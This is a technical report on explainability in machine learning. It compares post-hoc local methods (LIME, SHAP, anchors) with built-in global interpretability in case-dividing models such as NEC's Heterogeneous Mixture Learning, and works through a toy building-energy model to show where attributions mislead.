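# Global and local explainability: can models that divide their inputs into cases show their rules at training time?

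## What is the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining a model?

A machine-learning model is a formula or set of rules that a computer has fitted to past examples so that it can produce outputs for new ones. An output might be a credit score, a diagnosis, or a forecast of how much energy a building will use. Explainability research looks for ways to give people the reasons behind these outputs. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output on one input, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all the inputs it has to handle. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) illustrates the difference with a scientist who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation (global) and an applicant who wants to know why a lender turned down one loan (local).

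The Japanese technology company NEC sells a method, Heterogeneous Mixture Learning, that it says does more than explain single outputs. *AI-Based Fraud and Risk Detection Service Ensures Transparency* (Sugiyama, published in NEC's technical journal in Japanese in October 2020 and in English in January 2021) describes how banks use the method to screen transactions for money laundering. Banks have to tell the authorities why they find a transaction suspicious, so they need alarms that come with reasons. The article compares the method with LIME and SHAP, two popular procedures that estimate how much each input contributed to a single output. It says that LIME and SHAP explain particular inputs after a model already exists, whereas NEC's method is explainable "to the point where an AI model is generated". The English wording is unclear, but the Japanese original, *業務の効率化・高度化と説明可能性を両立する「AI 不正・リスク検知サービス」*,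 plainly says that the model has its explanatory function from the moment training produces it.

This is possible because the method automatically divides the data into cases and applies a different rule in each. In Sugiyama's diagram, five true-or-false tests sort transactions into six groups, and features have positive or negative weights that push a judgment one way or the other. One group might hold student accounts whose transactions average under 5,000 yen, and the reason for suspicion might be many transfers to different recipients from an account with a constantly low balance. In a case-dividing model like this, a switch (or gate) assigns each input to a case, and an expert, meaning a simple rule or formula, produces the output for that case. NEC's *Heterogeneous Mixture Learning Technology* also lists retail ordering and loan screening among the uses.

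Sugiyama reports no experiment on explainability, and the article is partly a sales document, but its comparison of LIME with Heterogeneous Mixture Learning is a useful starting point because it conflates three distinctions. The first is scope, or whether the explanation covers one output or the whole model. The second is source, or whether a separate procedure computes the explanation or a person can read it from the model's own structure. The third is time, or whether the explanation is available once training ends or has to be computed again for each prediction. The two methods differ on all three, but many other methods combine these properties in other ways.

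### Four terms and a small example

A feature is a measurable property of whatever the model makes predictions about, such as the outdoor temperature or the number of late payments on an account. A linear formula multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_n x_n$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, gave three reasons why people can read such a formula: the features correspond to things people have observed, each coefficient shows the direction and size of a contribution, and the contributions add, so people can interpret each one separately.

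A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests on the features, and each path from the first test to a final answer is an if-then rule. A neural network multiplies the features by learned weights and applies non-linear transformations, over many layers. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which no human could follow.

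An invented case-dividing model makes the distinctions concrete. It forecasts a building's energy demand relative to the building's average:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{on working days} \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{on closed days} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_1$ is the outdoor temperature, $x_2$ the number of people present, $x_3$ the load on the servers and $x_4$ the hours the pumps run. Each is measured as a deviation from its average, so it has mean zero, and in units that make every coefficient 1. We assume that the features are independent of each other and of the kind of day, and that the two kinds of day are equally likely. Independence would fail in a real building, since few people turn up on closed days, but assuming it simplifies the arithmetic. The calendar is the switch, and the two sums are the experts.

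### Scope: one output or all of them

On a working day with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = -1$ and $x_4 = 3$, the forecast is 3. A local explanation is that temperature contributed 2, people contributed 1, and the servers and pumps contributed nothing. On a closed day with the same readings, the forecast is 2, with $-1$ from the servers and 3 from the pumps. A global explanation has to cover both days, and the fullest one available is the two formulas together with the condition for choosing between them.

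Sources differ on how much an explanation must contain to count as global. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) requires that a person can understand the model's whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. The March 2025 draft of *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, requires only an overall understanding of the model's typical operation, and a list of the features that determine the outputs is enough. The pair of formulas for the building meets both standards. A list such as "kind of day, temperature, people, servers, pumps" meets only the ISO/IEC standard and omits the division into cases.

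Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, made the difference in scope exact. They consider a set $S$ of features and ask whether fixing those features settles the output whatever values the others take. Write $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for an input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the rest from some other input $z$. Then $S$ is a local sufficient reason for the output at $x$ if

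$$\forall z: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

and a global sufficient reason if the same holds for every $x$ as well:

$$\forall x, z: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

A global sufficient reason meets the same condition as a local one, but for every prediction instead of just one. On a working day, the inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and the kind of day form a local sufficient reason, because once they are fixed the forecast stays the same whatever the servers and pumps do. The only global sufficient reason is the full set of five inputs, since each of them matters on some day.

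Bassan and colleagues proved that whether a whole model is harder to explain than a single prediction depends on the type of model. For linear models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a computer can find the smallest local sufficient reason in polynomial time (time that grows only as some fixed power of the number of features), but the global version is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. For decision trees, the global task takes polynomial time and the local one is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known for it either. The local task is also harder than the global one for neural networks. These results concern one formal notion of explanation, and a person reading a printed tree isn't solving that problem. They do show that we can't assume a model is easy to explain as a whole because its individual predictions are, or the reverse.

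### Source: added afterwards or part of the model

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a model after training. A model has built-in interpretability if a person can read the structure that produces its predictions. The ISO/IEC draft sensibly adds that access alone is not enough. Anyone with the files can print out millions of parameters, but the printout will usually be unintelligible.

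NEC's comparison pairs post-hoc with local and built-in with global. Both of the other pairings exist.

One common post-hoc global method is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and interpret the surrogate instead. Guidotti and colleagues judge a surrogate by its fidelity, or how closely its outputs agree with those of the original. Another common method is permutation feature importance, which shuffles the values of one feature across the data and measures how much the model's error grows. Suppose the building's four features all have variance $\sigma^2$ and the model's forecasts are exact. Shuffling any one feature affects the forecast only on the half of days when the model uses that feature, and raises the mean squared error by $\sigma^2$. Shuffling the day labels raises it by $2\sigma^2$. These five numbers correctly describe the model over all its inputs,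 but someone who saw only them would conclude that the kind of day matters most and that the other four features matter equally. They could not tell that two of the four are irrelevant on any given day.

The remaining pairing, built-in and local, is less familiar. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from a linear formula and let the coefficients depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$$

A neural network produces the coefficients $\theta(x)$ separately for each input. Without further constraints, the model would be no easier to understand than any other network, because the coefficients could change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Training therefore penalises any gap between $\theta(x)$ and the slope of the model around $x$, which pushes the model to behave like a linear formula near each input. In the full version, the coefficients can apply to learned concepts, such as the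 strokes in a handwritten digit, instead of raw features. The coefficients that explain a prediction are the ones that produced it, so the interpretability is built in. But it is only local, and the network that generates the coefficients stays opaque. This limit is deliberate, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that global readability would mean sacrificing capacity.

One example for each combination:

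| | Local: one output | Global: all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Post-hoc** | LIME, which fits a small linear formula around one input | Permutation feature importance, which measures how much the model's error depends on each feature |
| **Built-in** | A self-explaining neural network, which produces coefficients for each input | A short decision tree, which a person can read from top to bottom |

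Reference works don't always apply the distinction between local and global to both post-hoc and inherently interpretable methods. The contents list of the edition that ISO/IEC published in September 2025 applies it only to post-hoc methods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to inherently interpretable methods, separating coefficients that all inputs share from coefficients specific to each input.

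That split also places case-dividing models between linear formulas and self-explaining networks. In a linear formula, $\theta$ is the same for every input, while in a self-explaining network it can be different for each one. In the building model, $\theta$ takes exactly two values, $(1,1,0,0)$ on working days and $(0,0,1,1)$ on closed days, and the calendar determines which one applies. A case-dividing model's coefficients can vary, but only among a limited number of settings, and the model counts as globally readable only if people can read both the switch and the experts.

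The table's two rows are less distinct than they look. Molnar gives the example of linear regression, where a feature's Shapley value for a prediction is the feature's value times its coefficient, minus the average of that product over the data. SHAP computes these same Shapley values, so for this model the post-hoc explanation and the built-in one are the same numbers.

### Time: at training or at each prediction

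Built-in interpretability is different from interpretability that is available from the start, but the two are easy to confuse, and Sugiyama's wording encourages the confusion. Self-explaining networks are interpretable by architecture, yet they have no coefficients to inspect when training ends, because the coefficients for an input don't exist until the input arrives. Conversely, a surrogate tree is post-hoc by definition, but an analyst can train it the day after the original model is finished and study it for a month before anyone puts the original to use.

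Sugiyama's practical complaint is that a bank relying on LIME or SHAP needs ongoing additional analysis of the model's judgments and has to design its system to accommodate it. This is a fair point against per-prediction methods, but it doesn't apply to post-hoc global methods, which an analyst can run once.

Legal scholars have drawn a similar distinction, based on when a decision is made rather than when a model is trained. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) separated explanations given before an automated decision from those given after it. Before scoring an applicant, a lender can describe the scoring system in general, including the data it considers, the categories in its decision tree and the purpose of the score. Afterwards, the lender can also explain the applicant's own score. Wachter and colleagues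 argue that an explanation given before the decision can logically address only the system, because the rationale for a specific decision cannot be known until the decision is made. They make an exception for simple or linear models that the lender fully discloses, since people can in principle use these to predict the rationale for a specific decision.

That exception is the most valuable thing a readable model could offer, and it is the strongest version of NEC's claim. Anyone who has the building's two formulas can work out today why a hot, crowded working day next August will get a high forecast. They can do this with assumed readings, without running the model or waiting for the day.

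### What it takes to read a model

This report has so far used "readable" without defining it, though people disagree considerably about what it means. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model transparent.

*Simulatability* applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton adds that this could refer either to the size of the model or to the computation one prediction takes. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, since a tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen tests for any one input. A person could then follow each prediction by hand without understanding the tree as a whole, so the distinction between local and global explanation also applies within a single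 model.

*Decomposability* means that each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The inputs have to be meaningful, so a model that uses anonymous or heavily engineered inputs isn't decomposable, however simple its formula.

*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for modern deep learning.

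The building model is easy to simulate (one look at the calendar, one addition) and easy to decompose. Being made of linear formulas doesn't guarantee either property, and Lipton doubts that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable as a class. Nobody can hold a linear formula in mind if it has enough features, and a compact neural network could be more transparent. Linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to match a neural network's accuracy, and then they lose decomposability. Even a short formula with plain features can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

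Something similar happens in the building example if an analyst leaves out the kind of day and fits a single linear formula to all the data. Every feature gets a coefficient of ½. The formula is short and easy to read, but it is wrong about every feature on every day, because a feature's true effect is always either 1 or 0.

Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to choose a specific definition first. By that standard, Sugiyama's claim is mainly about decomposability, because bank staff can put the condition for each group of transactions into words and each weight belongs to a named feature. Simulatability depends on how many groups and weights a working model contains, and the six groups in the article are only an illustration.

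## How are single predictions explained after the fact?

LIME, SHAP and anchors are three post-hoc methods for explaining a single prediction. They run the model on many altered copies of the input and work out from the results which features mattered. Because they don't look inside the model, they work the same way on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a short formula. LIME and SHAP return an attribution, a number for each feature's contribution, while anchors returns a rule.

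We can check all three on the building model because we know its two formulas. Take a working day with temperature $x_1 = 0.2$, people $x_2 = 0.1$, server load $x_3 = 0.8$ and pump hours $x_4 = 0.6$, each given as the difference from its average. The forecast is $x_1 + x_2 = 0.3$, so a correct explanation of how the model reached it should attribute 0.2 to temperature, 0.1 to people and nothing to servers or pumps, despite their high readings.

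### LIME: fit a simple formula nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method relies on the assumption that even a complicated model behaves roughly like a linear formula close to any one input. The procedure has four steps.

1. Perturb: make $N$ altered copies of the input. For text this means deleting random words, for images greying out random patches, and for a row of a table drawing new values for some of the columns.
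2. Query: run the model on every copy and record the output.
3. Weight: give each copy $z$ a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original $x$,

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. Fit: find the linear formula $g$, using at most $K$ features, that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

The limit $K$ makes the formula sparse. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is too slow, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then fits the coefficients by ordinary least squares. The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how far away a copy can be and still count as nearby.

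The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the speed of the model and on $N$, the number of altered copies of the input, but not on the size of the dataset. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, and around 10 minutes for an image-recognition network.

The LIME paper's best argument for its method is the example of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that one prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. No one could have detected this from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

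LIME's accuracy on the building depends on whether its copies cross the switch. We use a simplified LIME that keeps the raw readings, whereas the standard version for tables first sorts numbers into quartiles. If every copy is a working day, the model equals $x_1 + x_2$ on all of them. The fit then returns coefficients of 1, 1, 0 and 0 at any kernel width, and multiplying these by the day's readings gives the correct contributions of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.

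Suppose LIME also redraws the kind of day, so that half the copies are closed days. No single linear formula fits both halves. Let $p$ be the share of the total weight on working-day copies. Since the features are independent and the kernel treats them separately, the best-fitting coefficient for each feature is the weighted average of its true coefficients in the two cases. This average is $p$ for temperature and people, and $1-p$ for servers and pumps.

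The kernel width determines $p$. The default in LIME's source code, *lime tabular*, is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 1.68 for our five columns. If a changed day counts as a distance of 1, closed-day copies keep about 70% of their weight and $p$ is 0.59. Server load then contributes $0.41 \times 0.8 = 0.33$, nearly three times temperature's 0.12. Halving the width for the same model and day raises $p$ to 0.81, and temperature then contributes slightly more (0.161) than server load (0.155).

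One fix is to draw the copies close to the input instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards. SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter on this choice, notes that some researchers prefer this approach. It would help when a model switches between cases based on temperature, but it helps less when the switch depends on the type of day, because no type of day is only slightly different from a working day.

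### SHAP: share out the difference from the average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP the features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this prediction and the average one. Let $v(S)$ be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in a full set $F$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

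$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction comes from revealing the features one at a time and averaging, over all possible orders, how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ is revealed.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every combination of other features. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it holds only for a given value function $v$.

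Choosing $v$ is harder than it sounds, because most models can't run with inputs missing. The interventional value function fills the gaps with values from the data at large, regardless of what we already know:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ contains the known features at their actual values, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains the remaining features, drawn from the data. The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional version as an approximation that is exact when features are independent.

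Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. Their example is a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ with two yes-or-no features that always agree in the data. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above average. The conditional version attributes 1/4 to each feature, although the model never uses $x_2$, while the interventional version attributes the full 1/2 to $x_1$.

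Aas, Jullum and Løland object to the interventional version in work on risk management cited by *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods. They argue that it runs the model on combinations that never occur in practice and can produce implausibly large attributions for correlated features. Janzing and colleagues seem right to us when the goal is to explain what the model computes, but the objection matters when someone has built the model to mislead. The features in the building are independent, so both versions give the same attributions there.

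Computing Shapley values exactly requires $v$ for all $2^M$ subsets of the features, which is 32 subsets for the building and over a million for a model with 20 features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the manual for one implementation, gives a default of $2M + 2{,}048$ subsets per explanation, which is 2,088 for 20 features. If the model's output is averaged over 100 rows of data for each subset, explaining one prediction would take about 209,000 model outputs.

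### The working day, worked through

For the building, $v(S)$ depends on whether $S$ includes the kind of day. If it does, the model uses the working-day formula, and $v(S)$ is the sum of whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in $S$. If it doesn't, half of the filled-in days are closed, and $v(S)$ is half the sum of all the readings in $S$. When $S$ is empty, $v(S)$ is zero.

The effect of revealing a reading therefore depends only on whether the calendar was revealed first. In a random order, the calendar comes first half the time, so the Shapley value is the average of the two effects.

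| Feature | Effect if the day is already known | Effect if it isn't | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| People | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Server load | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Pump hours | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Revealing the kind of day restores the missing half of temperature and people, and removes the half that servers and pumps had been contributing. Each reading has a one-in-two chance of being on the table by then, so the kind of day gets

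$$\tfrac14(0.2 + 0.1) - \tfrac14(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.075 - 0.35 = -0.275$$

The five numbers add up to 0.3, as they must, but the largest positive share goes to server load, which the working-day formula ignores. The calendar's number includes $-0.35$, which exactly cancels the 0.20 and 0.15 that went to servers and pumps, but someone who saw only the five numbers couldn't know this.

SHAP's result is reasonable as an explanation of why this forecast differs from the average over all days, working and closed. For someone who hasn't looked at the calendar, a high server load is a reason to expect high demand, and learning that it is a working day removes that reason. The user also chooses the comparison group. According to SHAP's documentation, the user supplies a background dataset, from which the software fills in missing features. If the background contains only working days, $v(S)$ is the sum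 of whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known, and SHAP returns 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, with zero for the kind of day.

We think this defence is correct, but it helps least when an explanation is most needed, because the analyst must already know that the model applies different rules depending on the calendar to choose working days as the background. The analyst can't detect the problem from the output, since the average forecast is zero in both backgrounds and both lists add up to 0.3.

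### Anchors: find a rule that settles the output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, moved from weights to if-then rules. Let $A$ be a set of conditions that the input $x$ meets, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of altered copies. Two numbers describe the rule:

$$\text{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[z \text{ meets } A\big]$$

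An anchor is a rule that keeps the prediction the same in most altered copies of the input that meet its conditions. The share of those copies that keep the prediction is the rule's precision, which must reach a threshold, usually 0.95. Coverage is how many copies meet the conditions, and the method looks for the anchor with the most coverage. For a film review containing "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad", and the model almost always predicts a positive review when both words appear. Anchors relax the local sufficient reason of Bassan and colleagues, which must guarantee the same output every time.

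There are too many possible rules to test them all, so the search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the most precise partial rules in each round. A sampling algorithm concentrates the model runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Each explanation took Ribeiro and colleagues from a few seconds to a few minutes. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation of an open-source version, lists defaults of 100 model queries per batch and 10,000 samples for estimating coverage. Optimising coverage can also take too much computation. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of anchors for text, the default code looks for the shortest rule instead, since short rules tend to cover more.

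Anchors can need many conditions near a decision boundary, where almost any change flips the prediction. When a model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME might be more useful in such cases.

The standard method needs a category to hold fixed, so for the building we ask only whether the forecast is above average. We assume that readings are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 and that conditions use quartile boundaries. The best anchor is "working day, temperature between 0 and 0.5, people between 0 and 0.5". Its precision is 1 and its coverage is $\frac12 \times \frac14 \times \frac14$, or about 3%. It includes only the switch and the two active features, which is a better result than SHAP gave with the all-days background.

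The search could still miss the better rule. The most precise single conditions are a high server load and high pump hours, at 0.69 each, because each is informative on half of all days. "Working day" alone has a precision of 0.50. A search that keeps only one partial rule per round therefore starts with servers or pumps and ends with a four-condition rule containing at least one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues keep ten partial rules per round. Five features give only ten possible pairs, so the search keeps every pair and can reach the better rule.

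### What Shapley values measure in a model with cases

The trouble with SHAP on the building isn't a quirk of the numbers we picked. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, derived the Shapley values for any model that divides its inputs into box-shaped regions and applies a linear formula in each, assuming independent features. Their general formula is long, but for a feature $l$ that plays no part in the switch it reduces to

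$$\phi_l = \big(x_l - \mathbb{E}[X_l]\big)\sum_k c_k\, a_{l,k}$$

where $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's coefficient in case $k$. The weight $c_k$ is the probability that an input with some features filled in at random lands in case $k$, averaged over the orders in which the features appear. The weights add up to 1. In effect, SHAP replaces the coefficient that the model used with an average of the coefficients from all the cases. On a working day in the building, $c$ is 3/4 for the working-day formula and 1/4 for the closed-day one, which gives server load its $\frac14 \times 0.8 = 0.20$.

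The theorem is slightly narrower than its wording suggests. Amoukou and Brunel write that SHAP can credit features that are irrelevant both locally and globally, but by "globally irrelevant" they mean that the feature doesn't help draw the boundaries between cases. If a feature also has a zero coefficient in every case, the formula gives it zero credit. They also suggest that the problem extends to piecewise linear neural networks. That is plausible, but this theorem doesn't establish it, because the pieces of such networks are generally not boxes.

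They then measured how often the methods pick out the right features. Their simplest test model is essentially the building, with a numerical switch and one extra feature that has no effect. They counted a feature as truly important for an input if it had a non-zero coefficient in the formula that applies to that input, and they left the switch out of the ranking. If an input has $k$ truly important features, a method's score is the share of them that appear in its top $k$. Their own regional method groups inputs on which the model relies on similar features and reports one importance list per group.

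| Test model | SHAP | LIME | Regional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas, two cases | 41% | 53% | 97% |
| Squares and roots, two cases | 30% | 43% | 86% |
| Products of features, two switches | 44% | 44% | 67% |

A purely global importance measure, which gives every input the same list, scored 50% on all three. These are averages over 50 runs.

These results call for caution because Amoukou and Brunel tested their own method, and did so on models made of distinct cases, the structure it looks for. They also defined truth, in effect, by which formula the model used, whereas SHAP with an all-days background measures something different.

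The 41% is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. In this model, exact Shapley values are 3/4 of the reading for active features and 1/4 for inactive ones. With evenly spread readings, we calculate that an active feature should make the top two about 80% of the time. Picking two of the five candidates at random would include it 40% of the time. Amoukou and Brunel used the exact explainer from the SHAP library, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap, and we don't see what else in their set-up would. The theorem is solid evidence that SHAP mixes the cases together, but we wouldn't put much weight on the 41% as a measure of how often this leads to the wrong ranking. Even at 80%, SHAP would miss one active feature in five, which would be a poor result for exact computation on such a simple model.

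In their timings on California housing data, explaining a whole set of inputs one prediction at a time took 20.7 seconds with SHAP and 34.7 seconds with LIME. The regional method took 33.5 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to produce the explanations.

### Disagreement, instability and manipulation

By now we have several attributions for the same forecast from the same model.

| Method | Temperature | People | Servers | Pumps |
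|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, working-day copies only | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, both kinds of day, default width | 0.118 | 0.059 | 0.330 | 0.247 |
| LIME, both kinds of day, half that width | 0.161 | 0.081 | 0.155 | 0.117 |
| SHAP, compared with all days | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| SHAP, compared with working days | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

LIME and SHAP disagree partly because they weight the altered copies differently. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so with five features, a copy that keeps only one original value counts as much as a copy that changes only one. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's default settings don't recover Shapley values, and treated this as a flaw. It could just as well be an advantage for someone who wants to know how the model behaves near one input.

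Different versions of SHAP can also give different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Sundararajan and Najmi, who list four different quantities that are all called Shapley values for model explanation. An attribution labelled "SHAP" is hard to interpret without its value function and background data.

A single method can also give unstable explanations. LIME draws its copies at random, and Amoukou and Brunel cite three earlier studies in which repeated runs on the same model and input gave different explanations. They also tested the effect of kernel width, using a forest of decision trees trained on German credit data with 1,000 cases and 20 features. Halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of LIME's coefficients, so a feature that had counted in an applicant's favour now counted against them, or vice versa. Drawing more samples reduces the randomness but doesn't show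 which kernel width is correct. According to SHAP's documentation, more samples also make the estimates from its own sampling method less random.

Then there is the possibility that someone builds a model to produce misleading explanations. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, cite a proof that two piecewise linear models can behave identically around an input and still get arbitrarily different SHAP attributions, because of differences elsewhere. The building shows how easily this happens. Change the closed-day formula to $x_3 + x_4 - 3x_1$ and leave the working-day formula alone. Temperature's attribution on our working day becomes

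$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times (-3)\right) = 0$$

It is zero on every other working day too, although temperature still drives the forecast exactly as before.

In this version, anyone who checked the closed-day forecasts would notice the strange behaviour. A more careful builder would put it only on combinations that never occur, such as a closed day with a full building. Interventional SHAP would run the model on those combinations because it mixes values from different days, and so would LIME if it redraws columns separately. The objection from Aas and colleagues is strong here. The argument shows that manipulation is possible, but not how common it is.

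Gajewski and colleagues propose filling in absent features with values from a narrow range around the input, and scoring each feature by how much fixing it reduces the variation in the output. If we keep the kind of day fixed, the method gives servers and pumps a score of zero on our working day, and the closed-day formula cannot affect the result. It also gives temperature and people equal scores, even though temperature contributed twice as much to this forecast, because it measures how sensitive the model is to each feature, not how far the day's reading was from average.

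## How much does one explained prediction reveal about the rest of the model?

A correct explanation of the building's forecast on our working day attributes 0.2 to temperature and 0.1 to people. The recipient will probably apply it to other days too, for example by assuming that a warmer day would get a higher forecast. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, for data in tables, whether an explanation supports any conclusion of this kind depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. The common methods guarantee nothing about other inputs if the model could be arbitrarily complicated, but they start to guarantee something once the recipient knows that the model is simple.

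### Ruling out behaviour

The recipient starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model $f$ might be, such as all linear formulas or all decision trees. Seeing the prediction at an input $x_0$ narrows the class, and seeing the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ may narrow it further:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

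An explanation can rule out a few functions and still not be useful. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf (the end of a path through the tree), so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A slope of zero at $x_0$ therefore rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at $x_0$, and moving that boundary slightly gives a tree with almost the same outputs.

Günther and colleagues therefore compare what the two classes can do on a random sample $S$ of other inputs. Write $\mathcal{F}|_S$ for all the patterns of outputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce on $S$. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

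$$P_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

An explanation is informative if it has a positive probability of ruling out a pattern that the prediction alone left open. This is a weak requirement, since an explanation can meet it by restricting the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$.

Two classes of functions show how much the background knowledge matters. The first contains all linear formulas with bounded coefficients, and the second contains every smooth function within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The explanation is the gradient, which lists the model's slope with respect to each feature.

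For a linear formula, the prediction and the gradient at one input determine the whole model. For a near-linear one, the gradient is worthless. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

This function stays within 0.01 of the straight line $x$, but its slope varies between $-9$ and 11, falling from 11 at $x = 0$ to about $-9$ at $x = 0.0031$. The general proof starts with any function in the class that makes the right prediction at $x_0$, and any finite sample. It replaces the function with $f$ inside a ball around $x_0$ that is too small to contain any of the sample, and joins the two smoothly. The result has $f$'s gradient at $x_0$ and the original function's outputs on the sample, so knowing the gradient does not rule out any such outputs.

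The gradient doesn't add to what the recipient knows about a near-linear model, but the recipient still knows a lot, because a handful of predictions would be enough to locate the line to within about $\varepsilon$.

### What each method needs

The same surgery makes gradients uninformative for smooth functions in general, even when the slopes are bounded, and a similar argument covers polynomials of any degree. Gradients become informative when the slopes can change only slowly. If they change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

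$$\big|f(y) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(y - x_0)\big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|y - x_0\|^2$$

With $\beta = 2$, extending the slope to an input 0.1 away gives an error of at most 0.01. A provider could also report a radius within which the gradient is stable, and Günther and colleagues prove that this is enough.

SHAP can also be defeated, even though it uses the model's outputs far from $x_0$. Interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. When all features are continuous, as the theorem assumes, a random sample contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled input, assign any output there, and restore the average by adjusting the output in one more box, all without changing the SHAP values at $x_0$. The result also holds for sums of one-feature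 trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in that class.

Limiting the depth changes this. A tree with at most $K$ levels of tests has at most $2^K$ leaves, and a sample can occupy all of them. Then no spare box remains to correct the average, so some patterns of outputs conflict with the SHAP values.

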